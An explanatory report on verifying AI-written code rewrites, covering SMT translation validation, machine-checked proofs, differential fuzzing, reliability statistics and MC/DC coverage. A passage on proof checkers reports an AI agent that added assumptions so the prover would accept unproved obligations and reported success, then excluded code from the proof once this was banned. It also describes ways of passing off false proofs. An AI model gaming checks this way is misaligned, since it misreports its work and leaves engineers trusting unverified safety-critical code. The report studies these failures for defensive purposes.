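Translation validation, the checking of one translation at a time, often means turning both programs into logical formulas and searching for an input that breaks the refinement. For the midpoint functions, such an input would have to meet all of these conditions:

- 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi
- lo + hi does not overflow
- mid_new overflows, or mid_new(lo, hi) ≠ mid_old(lo, hi)

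An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that meet such conditions. It can treat each integer as 32 unknown bits and each addition as a circuit of logical operations on them. When a few bits lead to a contradiction, the solver rules out every input that contains that combination, so it doesn't have to try all 2⁶⁴ pairs. It returns "unsat" if no values meet the conditions, which means that the new function refines the old one for all permitted inputs. If it finds values that do, it returns "sat" with those values as a counterexample. If an engineer leaves out the first condition, the solver will return a pair such as −3 and 0, even though the rewrite is fine for its purpose.

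In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) checked AI translations of eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel. A model translated 115 of them from C to Rust. The researchers' tool then executed both compiled versions of each program symbolically, with unknowns in place of numbers, and used the solver Z3 to check whether their return values, stored data or output events could differ. It proved 109 translations equivalent and three partly equivalent. The other three were too complex for the symbolic execution. The kernel accepts only eBPF programs that are certain to finish, which makes them easier to check than most software.

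A counterexample does not show which of the two programs is wrong. The Heimdall project found nine bugs in the original C programs, and their developers have since fixed eight. In Katran, Meta's program for distributing network traffic, someone had typed = instead of ==, so the code overwrote a value it should have compared. A faithful translation would have kept this mistake. Dasu and colleagues therefore prove equivalence only for runs that do not trigger certain kinds of fault. A model then sorts the counterexamples into translation errors and bugs in the original. When the model classifies a counterexample as a bug in the original, the tool stops and reports it, because accepting every such classification could hide a bad translation.

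### What a bound leaves out

Loops are harder to check because a formula has a fixed length and a loop can run any number of times. Bounded model checking copies the loop body a fixed number of times, say 14, and gives the resulting loop-free program to a solver. If the solver finds no difference, the two programs agree on every input that needs at most 14 passes.

In binary search, each pass halves the range, so 14 passes are enough for a table of up to 16,383 entries. Suppose the model's rewrite stops after 20 passes so that the search always ends. A check limited to 14 passes will find no difference from the old search. But a table of two million entries can need 21 passes, so the new search will miss some entries that the old one finds.

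If the controller's table has only 10,000 entries, the same check covers every possible run, so it is a full proof. A bounded model checker can confirm this by using the solver to check whether a 15th pass is possible. Safety-critical code often has fixed loop limits, so the method suits it better than it suits software in general.

In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) ran VERT, an existing checker that combines random testing with a 14-pass bound, on 519 C programs that a GPT-6 model had translated into Rust. VERT validated 158 translations, reported counterexamples for 132 and gave no result for 229. Of the 132 reports, 120 were false alarms, because the researchers had a full proof that the translation was correct. In 65 of the false alarms, a missing precondition let VERT use inputs that the function does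 not permit, such as an array with the wrong length. In another 32, VERT required equal outputs, although refinement was enough for correctness.

### C-to-Rust proofs without a bound

Kim and colleagues obtained those full proofs with their tool R2C2, which has produced some of the strongest results so far for C-to-Rust translation. R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that C and Rust compilers share, because no formal description covers both languages in the same terms. An AI agent then writes a proof that the Rust program refines the C program, and the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks it.

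Such a proof can cover a loop of any length by using an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. For the two binary searches, the invariant is that both have the same lo and hi, and that lo is not negative. The loop continues only while lo ≤ hi, so the precondition of the midpoint functions is met on every pass. If the old sum overflows, its behaviour is undefined and there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise both searches compute the same midpoint, read the same table entry and change lo or hi in the same way, so the invariant is true for the next pass. The argument fails for the search that stops after 20 passes, because one loop can end while the other continues.

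R2C2 proved 486 of the 519 translations correct, produced counterexamples for 26 and failed on seven that used features it does not support. Only three of the 26 were real errors. In one, which VERT did not find, the C program stored a string's length in a 32-bit integer. Given a string of 2³² + 3 characters, it stored the length as 3 and copied three characters, whereas the Rust program tried to process the whole string and stopped with an error.

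The other two errors appeared only when the computer ran out of memory. The C code received a null pointer and could continue, while the Rust code stopped. Kim and colleagues note that some users may want to accept this difference because running out of memory is rare. It may be less rare on a small controller, where a program that stops could be a hazard.

Signed integer overflow caused 20 of the 23 false alarms. The compiler had sometimes turned the undefined result into a specific wrapped-around value, and R2C2 then required the Rust program to match the behaviour that followed from that value. A person had to examine each case to see that the alarm was false.

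A proof or counterexample took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time. But the programs were short, averaging 13 lines, with the longest at 154. For a 312-line image-compression library, the proofs for reading and writing files took 12.6 and 7.0 hours respectively. The researchers also chose the permitted inputs for each of the 519 programs by hand, so the proofs depend on human judgements about which conditions to require, such as 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi.

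### Proving code against a specification

When a model writes a component from requirements, there is no old version to refine. Deductive verification compares the code with a specification instead. Someone writes a precondition and a postcondition for each function, and the postcondition states what must be true of the result. A tool then generates logical statements, called proof obligations, that together imply that the code meets the specification.

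For the midpoint function, the postcondition could be lo ≤ result ≤ hi. This is enough to keep binary search inside its table, but a function that always returned lo would satisfy it too. A stronger postcondition would require the exact midpoint.

| Tool | Code it verifies | How it establishes a proof |
|---|---|---|
| SPARK | A subset of the language Ada | SMT solvers, with a proof assistant for hard cases |
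| Dafny | Programs in its own language | An SMT solver |
| Verus | Rust | An SMT solver |
| Lean | Programs in its own language, or translated into it | A person or model supplies the proof, and a small program checks it |

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains that Verus accepts a function only if the solver Z3 returns "unsat" for every query about it. Solvers like Z3 work automatically but accept only a simple logical language. They are predictable enough that Amazon runs one a billion times a day to check the security of stored files, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Programmers still often have to supply loop invariants and other hints, which Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) calls a barrier to wider use.

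Lean can express almost any mathematics, but someone has to write the proofs, and AI models increasingly do. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated production cryptography code from Rust into Lean and had AI systems complete the proofs.

A proof about a translated program may not apply to the original. For example, Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, and its division turns −3 / 2 into −2. The two midpoint formulas therefore agree for all integers in Dafny, but the C functions give different results for −3 and 0.

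### FORGE

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, which checks models extracted from AI-written Java. Claude Opus 4.8 first writes a robot controller from numbered requirements, using a restricted form of Java. FORGE then extracts a state machine, a description of the controller's operating modes and the conditions for moving between them. From the code and the state machine it generates input for three verifiers:

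- Dafny checks the precondition and postcondition of each move between modes.
- FDR4 explores the state machine to check that it cannot get stuck or cycle internally for ever.
- Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks that every mode has a way to continue and that certain invariants stay true.

If a verifier rejects an attempt, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction about particular lines of Java and gives it to the model for the next attempt. A further check rejects proofs that passed only because there was nothing to prove.

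The researchers tried FORGE on a ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The generated programs had between 221 and 618 lines. All 15 runs, five per controller, passed every check within two or three rounds, while none of 30 single attempts without feedback did. In another 15 runs the researchers hid only the verifiers' results from the model, and all of them ended with code that failed at least one verifier. Dafny alone exposed the problem in six of these runs and Isabelle alone in two, so a single verifier would have missed some failures.

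The result of zero out of 30 makes the unaided model look worse than it was. Eleven of those programs did not compile, which an ordinary coding agent would have noticed and tried to fix. All ten attempts at the ground robot used "clock" as a name, which clashed with a reserved word in the verification tools. The runs with hidden results are better evidence, because the model could still correct compiler errors in those runs.

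Passing the verifiers also does not prove that the Java meets its requirements, because FORGE derives the Dafny contracts from the generated Java. If the model makes the underwater vehicle turn away from an obstacle at 5 metres when the requirement is 10, the contract will probably contain the 5 too. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with the requirements finds missing code but not incorrect code. They also have no proof that the extracted models mean the same as the Java, so they offer the results as evidence for an engineer to review.

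### AI-written proofs of real software

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify encryption and network software in SPARK. Agents wrote nearly all of the collection's 77,700 lines, and the tools proved all 49,280 proof obligations. Philipp spent about six hours supervising one encryption component, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. For most of the collection, the proofs rule out overflows, out-of-bounds access and similar run-time errors. Only some components, such as AES encryption, also have a proof that they compute the right function.

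Companies are starting to sell this approach for safety-critical work. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (2026) presents GNAT Foundry, a product that pairs AI code generation with SPARK proof. AdaCore also sells the SPARK tools.

Agents can write proofs about existing code too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that people wrote without verification in mind. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs, some of which would crash the system. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code, or 240 to one, compared with about eight to one for CompCert, but the xv6 proof covers far more detail, down to the separate steps within each processor instruction. It also applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The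 researchers designed the overall approach and wrote the agents prompts totalling about three times the length of their paper.

The xv6 theorem limits what the system may output but does not require it to output anything. For the robot arm, doing nothing after a stop signal is the dangerous failure. Engineers would need a proof that the power shuts off in time.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems does not show how much of the autopilot they cover.

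de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports an AI rewrite of zlib, a widely used C compression library. The model converted the library to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for any data smaller than one gigabyte. The theorem does not mention the old library, and two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The rewrite also passed the test suite, which provides evidence that the theorem does not.

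### Why an untrusted model can write the proof

An engineer can distrust a model's code but accept its proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In Rocq, Lean and Isabelle, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If a model tried to prove that the two midpoint functions agree for all integers, it would eventually need −3 / 2 to equal −2. The kernel would reject that step because the formal definition of C's division gives −1.

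The software that helps to find a proof can therefore be faulty without making the result unsafe, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. SPARK, Dafny and Verus offer less of this protection, because their users usually have to trust the solver's answer and the software that turns the program into formulas.

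Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program pass off a false statement as proved, and one can prove anything from a false statement. A later version fixed three more faults that OpenAI had found through AI testing, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026). Lean's release notes record that one false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker.

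Triggering these faults takes a carefully constructed proof, so an honest mistake is unlikely to do it. But agents sometimes bypass a check instead of satisfying it. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, it added commands that made the prover assume them, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof.

Users can also weaken the guarantee without touching the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses a Lean option that accepts the result of running compiled code as a proof step. The result of one compiled text function contradicted the function's logical definition, which was enough to "prove" the theorem. A command that lists a proof's assumptions shows that a proof used this option.

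Kim and colleagues guard against such tricks by preventing the agent from weakening the final theorem and checking for added assumptions. *Lean4Lean* (2024) argues for independent checkers. These check a finished proof automatically, so a safety team can run several. Someone still has to read the theorem, because a kernel will accept a correct proof of a useless statement.

### What an input-output proof does not cover

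Two components can give the same results but take different amounts of time. Kim and colleagues give the example of a function that looks for duplicates in a list. The C version copies the list to the stack, the memory that holds the data of running functions. The Rust version copies it to the heap, a general pool from which programs request memory. A heap request can take an unpredictable time, and MISRA C forbids the standard functions for making one. If a model rewrote the stop function for the robot arm, engineers would have to establish its worst-case execution time again and compare it with the 1 ms allowance, even if they had proved that its outputs were the same.

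A rewrite can also change stack use. A binary search that calls itself gives the same results as one with a loop, but each call can take more of the stack. On a controller with little memory, the stack can grow into other data and corrupt it. Engineers therefore calculate the maximum stack use from the compiled program.

Proofs about integers do not carry over to floating-point numbers, because floating-point arithmetic rounds. In the common 64-bit format, with lo = −10¹⁶ and hi = 10¹⁶ + 2, the old midpoint formula gives 1, but the new one gives 0 because it rounds the distance between lo and hi. Compiler settings can also change the rounding. For this reason, Kim and colleagues switched off an optimisation that combines a multiplication and an addition into one operation. If a manufacturer switched it back on for the product, the proof would not cover the program it shipped.

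Concurrency, where several activities share the same data, can break a rewrite that is correct when it runs alone. Suppose an interrupt can change lo and hi, and the program reads them from memory at each use. With lo = 0 and hi = 10, the new formula first computes (hi − lo) / 2 = 5. If an interrupt then changes lo to 8, the program rereads lo and gets 8 + 5 = 13, which is outside the range. The old formula reads each variable only once, so it returns either 5 or 9. A proof must model interrupts to rule out this error, as the xv6 proof does.

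A proof that two versions of a component return the same outputs does not rule out side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing. For example, a car might check a secret code before it accepts new software. If the check stops at the first wrong character, an attacker can measure how long it takes and guess the code one character at a time. A version that always checks every character returns the same answers without this weakness. Philipp used separate timing tools to look for such leaks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that xv6 prevents one program from learning another's data.

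Every proof also assumes that whatever runs the program works as described. The corrupted flight-control data in the Airbus case would violate that assumption, even if the software were perfect. The description can also be wrong, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich showed when they found a bug in the official formal model of the processor. Philipp's proofs apply to the SPARK source, so a compiler bug could invalidate them for the compiled program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had an agent run the zlib rewrite more than 105 million times on generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs every Lean program and a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files.

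Finally, the specification may be wrong. Imperial College London points out that a complete formal specification can be longer and harder to write than the program. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, but the code swapped two fields when it calculated the encryption keys. The tools proved every obligation because no obligation covered the order of the fields. Philipp discovered the mistake when the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first encrypted message failed.

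## How much can testing and fuzzing show about equivalence?

Comparing the outputs of an original program and its rewrite on the same input is much easier than proving them equivalent, and it works on larger programs than most proofs so far have covered. If the outputs differ on any permitted input, the programs are not equivalent. Matching outputs show only that the programs agree on the input tested, so engineers must judge how much they can infer about other inputs.

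### Comparing two versions

Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Yang and colleagues found their compiler bugs this way. For a rewritten component, the procedure is:

```
repeat until the time runs out:
    x = generate a valid input
    a = normalise(old(x))
    b = normalise(new(x))
    if a and b differ:
        report shrink(x)
```

Suppose a model has rewritten a motor controller's binary search, which looks up values in a table of 10,000 entries. The test-input generator has to produce sorted tables, because binary search gives meaningless answers on unsorted ones. It should also take some of its search targets from the table. A random 32-bit number matches one of 10,000 entries only about once in 430,000 tries, so almost every test would otherwise end in "not found". *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a tool that has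 a language model write the generator, and the one it wrote for binary search does both.

Normalising removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or the last digits of a floating-point result, but it can also hide real faults. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined the published output of eleven systems that use language models to translate C to Rust. One of them, RustMap, had translated the compression program bzip2. Every file the translation compressed began with 5,000 zero bytes, and the ordinary bzip2 program rejects such files. The translation still passed RustMap's check, because the check ran a recovery tool that repaired each file before decompressing it.

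An equivalence test should compare everything a caller can observe, such as return values, printed output, exit codes, files and calls to other functions. DIFUZZI compares only return values and printed output, so it would miss a rewrite that returns the right answer but writes the wrong file.

The last step, shrinking, makes a mismatch easier to understand. If the two searches disagree on a table of 5,000 entries, the tool deletes some entries and runs both again. It keeps the smaller table if they still disagree and tries a different deletion if they don't. The result may be a table of two entries, which an engineer can trace by hand. Each smaller table must stay sorted, or the tool could replace a real mismatch with a meaningless one.

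### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running software on very many automatically generated inputs to find failures. Purely random inputs rarely get past the first checks in a program that expects structured data. A coverage-guided fuzzer therefore records which branches of the code each input reaches and builds on the inputs that reach new ones. When it compares two programs, it works like this:

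1. Start with a collection of sample inputs.
2. Pick one and change it slightly, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a few bytes.
3. Run both programs on the result and record the branches they take.
4. If the outputs differ, report the input.
5. If either program took a branch that no earlier input had reached, add the input to the collection.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a rewrite mishandles one 64-bit value, such as a particular command code. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. A hundred billion uniformly random inputs would have about a 5 in a billion chance of including that value.

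Coverage guidance can make this search easy. Suppose the program compares the code one byte at a time, with a separate branch after each match. An input whose first byte is correct reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it. If each change replaces one of the eight bytes with a random value, the next correct byte takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries on average, and all eight take about 16,000.

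If the program compares all 64 bits in one step, an input with seven correct bytes takes the same branch as one with none, so the fuzzer can't detect progress. Many fuzzers address this by copying constants from the program's comparisons into new inputs. That doesn't help with a message that ends in a checksum, because the correct checksum depends on the rest of the message. Engineers can solve this by making the generator calculate the checksum.

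Some faults involve no branch. In six of the translations that Hassnain tested, the C function returned a 64-bit integer, but the Rust function returned a 32-bit integer that overflowed. A small input and one that causes an overflow can take the same path through such a function, so coverage does not guide the fuzzer toward larger numbers.

Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of short Python and Java programs, with a default limit of 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds per pair. Its inputs reached 96% of the branches in the Python originals and 99% in the Java ones. The tool detected every non-equivalent program that differed from the original by a single planted change. It detected 92% of the non-equivalent programs that were written separately, which differ more in structure. Engineers who use branch coverage to decide whether they have tested enough can therefore miss differences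 even when coverage is nearly complete.

### Deciding which differences count

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) lists what engineers need to settle before they compare two programs: which inputs to permit, which outputs to compare, what to assume about stored state and outside dependencies, and how to treat runs that don't finish in time. A mistake in any of these can cause false alarms or hide real faults.

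If the permitted inputs are too broad, the test reports differences that could never occur in service, as VERT did when it tested arrays of the wrong length, and it misses real differences if the inputs are too narrow. Syzygy translated the compression program Zopfli from C to Rust, and the translation passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. Hassnain found that on an empty input, which those tests did not include, the C program writes a final block of data while the Rust program writes nothing.

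DIFUZZI tries each new generator on 100 random byte sequences and accepts it only if the original program finishes normally on all the resulting inputs. This filters out nonsensical inputs, but it also makes the test less likely to include inputs that the original rejects with an error. In a brake controller, the response to a bad sensor reading may be the most important thing to test.

C programs need a further check for undefined behaviour, because the language allows any result when it occurs. Hassnain counted a difference only if the C program ran under two compilers without warnings from tools that detect undefined behaviour, and gave the same result at three optimisation levels. These checks can miss undefined behaviour, and he excluded two defects by hand.

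Components whose output depends on earlier inputs are harder to test. The noise filter in STOP-01 uses recent readings, so each test has to be a sequence of readings, with both versions starting in the same state. Some faults appear only after a very long sequence. A millisecond counter overflows after almost 25 days, so a one-minute test that starts from zero will never reach the overflow. Engineers can start both versions with the counter just below its limit, if the code lets them set it.

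A program whose output depends on timing can produce different outputs from the same input. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) dropped 31 candidate tasks from a benchmark of AI rewrites because the original programs' tests gave different results on repeated runs.

Sometimes the new version is supposed to behave differently, for example because it fixes an overflow. Engineers can exclude that case from the comparison, but this also hides any unintended difference on the same inputs. In 12 of the 160 defects that Hassnain counted, the Rust version followed a bug fix or a recorded expected answer and the C version did not. He counted these as defects because he used the C program as the reference for correct behaviour. A safety team would have to check the requirement to see which version was right.

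### How often AI rewrites change behaviour

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often models change a program's behaviour when asked only to improve it. They took 364 Python programs from three collections of programming exercises and asked six models to make each program faster and, separately, simpler. The prompt included an instruction to return the program unchanged if the model could not improve it safely.

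This produced 4,368 rewrites. The researchers removed those that timed out or did not compile, which left 3,538. They then ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 fuzzer-generated inputs for whole programs or 2,000 for single functions. They classed a rewrite as non-equivalent if they found even one mismatch. GPT-4 had worked out the rules for valid inputs in an earlier project, and people had checked them.

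| Model | Rewrites that were not equivalent |
|---|---|
| Codestral | 35.1% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |

Simplifying a program changed its behaviour in roughly 26% of cases, about as often as speeding it up did. The rate was higher for whole programs (32%) than for the two collections of single functions (22% and 25%).

Of the 933 rewrites that were not equivalent, 202 (about 21.7%) passed all of the exercises' own tests. More tests did not help much. The tests missed 22.4% of the non-equivalent rewrites in the collection with about 21 tests per exercise, and 20.7% in the one with about eight. The researchers suspect that many of the extra tests followed the same paths through the code.

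*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the 21.7% is a share of the non-equivalent rewrites, not of all rewrites. An engineer whose rewrite has passed its tests needs to know what share of passing rewrites are non-equivalent. If every equivalent rewrite passed the tests, about 2,800 rewrites passed in all, and the 202 non-equivalent ones were about 7% of them.

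The rates also leave out the 830 rewrites that the researchers removed. Some may also have changed the program's behaviour, for instance by adding an endless loop. Others may have differed from the original only on inputs the fuzzer did not try.

Most of the models were already dated when the study appeared in February 2026. CodeLlama came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, although Olmo-3 was recent. The programs were also small exercises, unlike most embedded software. FrontierRefactor, by Wang and colleagues, used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and larger programs, with a median of 420 lines and a maximum of 48,000. Agents had to make each program faster, either in its own language or by rewriting it in another, without changing what callers could observe. The researchers then compared each new version with the original, using tests the agents had not seen.

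Of 1,080 attempts, 774 (72%) passed every comparison. Individual models ranged from 57% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Agents that stayed in the original language passed 86.5% of the time. When they changed language, they passed 65% of the time on modules (median 186 lines) but only 32.6% on packages (median 1,420 lines). Many failures were narrow. For example, one rewrite of a network-address package passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but got some obscure rules wrong.

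These results don't show whether newer models are better than the six in the earlier study, because the newer models had much harder tasks. The newer models are probably better on short programs, since Kim and colleagues found only three real errors in 519 translations by a GPT-6 model. The 72% probably also overstates equivalence, since a typical task had 57 fixed comparisons, while Dristi and Dwyer used 1,000 or 2,000 inputs.

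### Why wrong rewrites pass their tests

The eleven translation systems Hassnain tested each came with its own check, usually tests or fuzzing. He built the C and Rust programs, ran both on generated inputs and found 160 defects in 126 translations. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of these translations. For 81 of those, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect.

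VERT's records list one incorrect translation from C to Rust as having passed both fuzzing and bounded model checking. The C function returns n(2n − 1), while the Rust version sums a series to get n². Both return 0 for n = 0 and 1 for n = 1, but for n = 3 the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. The released fuzzing command only replayed saved inputs, and this function had none. The model checker never reached the statement that compared the two results, so it reported no mismatch.

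Mutation testing measures how good tests are by planting faults in the code and counting how many the tests catch. Hassnain took translations that agreed with the C code, changed one operator or constant at a time, and ran his tests again. They caught 91% of the planted faults in one system's code but only 20% in another's, a set of command-line utilities. In the utilities, most of the missed faults that could have mattered were in code that his tests never executed. His count of 160 defects is therefore probably too low.

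A faulty program can pass some of its tests even when any small error should make all its results wrong. In *Automated Creation of Source Code Variants of a Cryptographic Hash Function Implementation*, Pelofske, Urias and Liebrock (2024) had three early AI models rewrite parts of SHA-1, an algorithm in which changing one bit of the input alters the whole result. Several rewrites gave correct results for some of the standard test inputs and wrong results for others.

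### What a run without failures is worth

Statistics can turn a run of successful tests into a limit on how often a component fails. If each test has a probability p of failing, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. The controller in STOP-01 reads its input 100 times a second, so a fault that affected 0.3% of readings would appear about every three seconds.

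The bound applies only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the component will receive in service. Littlewood and Strigini stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. If the original program is the oracle, the bound also limits only how often the two versions disagree, and they may still agree on wrong outputs.

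For civil aircraft, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is reasonable, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

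Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a requirement ten times as strict, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. They make an exception for slow systems, which can be tested faster than they run in service. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average time to the first failure is about 16 months for a single copy. Tests of a flight-control computer can't be sped up this way because it already receives ten or more inputs a second.

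Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite data showing that, in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the changed program.

Testers also cannot infer how two programs behave on untested inputs by assuming that similar inputs give similar results. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but the C and Python versions of the increment function agree on the input 2,147,483,646 and can differ on the next integer.

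Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They argued that the limit then becomes whether engineers can trust the test software and the oracle. Hassnain found a test program that printed a failure message but exited with the success code. The system's check read only the exit code, so it would have accepted the translation however many times the test ran.

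The 3/n rule does not apply to coverage-guided fuzzing, because the fuzzer chooses inputs that reach new branches, regardless of how often those inputs occur in service, and each input depends on earlier ones. *STADS* (2018) proposes estimating the chance that the next input will reach a new path, as an upper limit on the chance that it will expose a new vulnerability. In one example, this estimate had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* found that estimators designed for purely random inputs substantially understate the risk when coverage guides the fuzzer. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer than estimated.

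### Trying every input

Fuzzing can disprove equivalence with one input for which the outputs differ, but it can prove equivalence only by trying every permitted input. Engineers can do that for some small functions. Testing the two midpoint functions on all pairs of integers would take centuries, but in a controller whose table has 10,000 entries, both positions lie between 0 and 9,999, and the lower one never exceeds the upper one. That leaves 50,005,000 pairs, which take 50 seconds to test at a million pairs a second.

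If the functions agree on all of those pairs, they are equivalent for that table. The engineers need no solver or formal description of C, and they have tested the compiled code that will run in the product. The result depends on the test software being correct and on the functions using only their two inputs. A function of one 32-bit number can also be tested exhaustively, since 4.3 billion values take about 72 minutes at the same speed, but each additional bit doubles the time.

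Stored state makes the number of cases grow much faster. The stop signal in STOP-01 is either on or off at each reading, so the 100 readings in one second can form 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. Engineers may be able to avoid testing sequences if both versions keep the same few variables. Suppose the controller has five operating modes and a filter that counts from 0 to 3. With two possible readings, there are 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 combinations of state and input. If both versions start in the same state, and give the same output and move to the same next state in all 40 combinations, they will agree on sequences of any length. If a model reorganised the variables during the rewrite, engineers would first have to work out which states of the new version correspond to which states of the old one.

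## What does code coverage show, and what does it miss?

Engineers can rarely test every input, so they need another way to judge whether they have tested enough. They often record which parts of the code ran during the tests, a measure called structural coverage. Coverage-guided fuzzers use these records to choose inputs, but in safety-critical work engineers use them mainly to find gaps in the tests.

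### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

Suppose the robot arm must cut its power if someone is inside the safety fence while the arm is moving, or if anyone presses the emergency button. Let a mean that someone is inside, b that the arm is moving and c that someone has pressed the button:

```c
if ((a && b) || c) {
    cut_power();
}
```

Here a, b and c are conditions, and the whole expression in the outer brackets is a decision.

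Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. One test does that here, with a and b true and c false (TTF). The same test would pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for NASA, cites a testing textbook's verdict that statement coverage is "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

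Branch coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Adding FTF achieves this, but the button isn't pressed in either test, so both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten c.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests which show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough for this decision:

| Test | Someone inside (a) | Arm moving (b) | Button pressed (c) | Cut the power? |
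|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | yes | yes | no | yes |
| FTF | no | yes | no | no |
| TFF | yes | no | no | no |
| TFT | yes | no | yes | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in a, and the outcome changes. In the same way, TTF and TFF isolate b, while TFF and TFT isolate c.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five aircraft units, about four in five had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

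The integrity level determines which kind of coverage a project needs:

| Coverage | Civil aircraft (DO-178C) | Cars (ISO 26262) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | DAL A, B and C | ASIL A and B |
| Branch | DAL A and B | ASIL B, C and D |
| MC/DC | DAL A | ASIL D |

The car column lists the levels for which ISO 26262 "highly recommends" each measure, and a company that chooses another method has to justify it. Aviation's version of branch coverage, called decision coverage, also counts logical expressions outside "if" statements and loops. Hayhurst and colleagues describe the aviation rules for DO-178B. LDRA, a company that sells coverage tools, says in its paper *Object Code Verification* that the successor standard, DO-178C, kept the text on coverage analysis largely unchanged.

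### How tools measure coverage

A coverage tool usually adds statements, called probes, to a copy of the program. In the example, the probes record a, b, c and the outcome each time the program reaches the decision. After the tests, the tool searches the records for pairs that isolate each condition.

Probes take time and memory, so engineers can't use the instrumented copy to check the 1 ms allowance in STOP-01. Probes can also change the code the compiler generates. Hayhurst and colleagues describe an expression that calls two functions, where the second relies on something the first has done. The compiled program might call them in the right order without the probes and in the wrong order with them. Engineers therefore usually run the same tests on both copies and compare the results. Hardware that monitors the processor can avoid changing the program, but it may count an instruction that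 the processor fetched but never executed.

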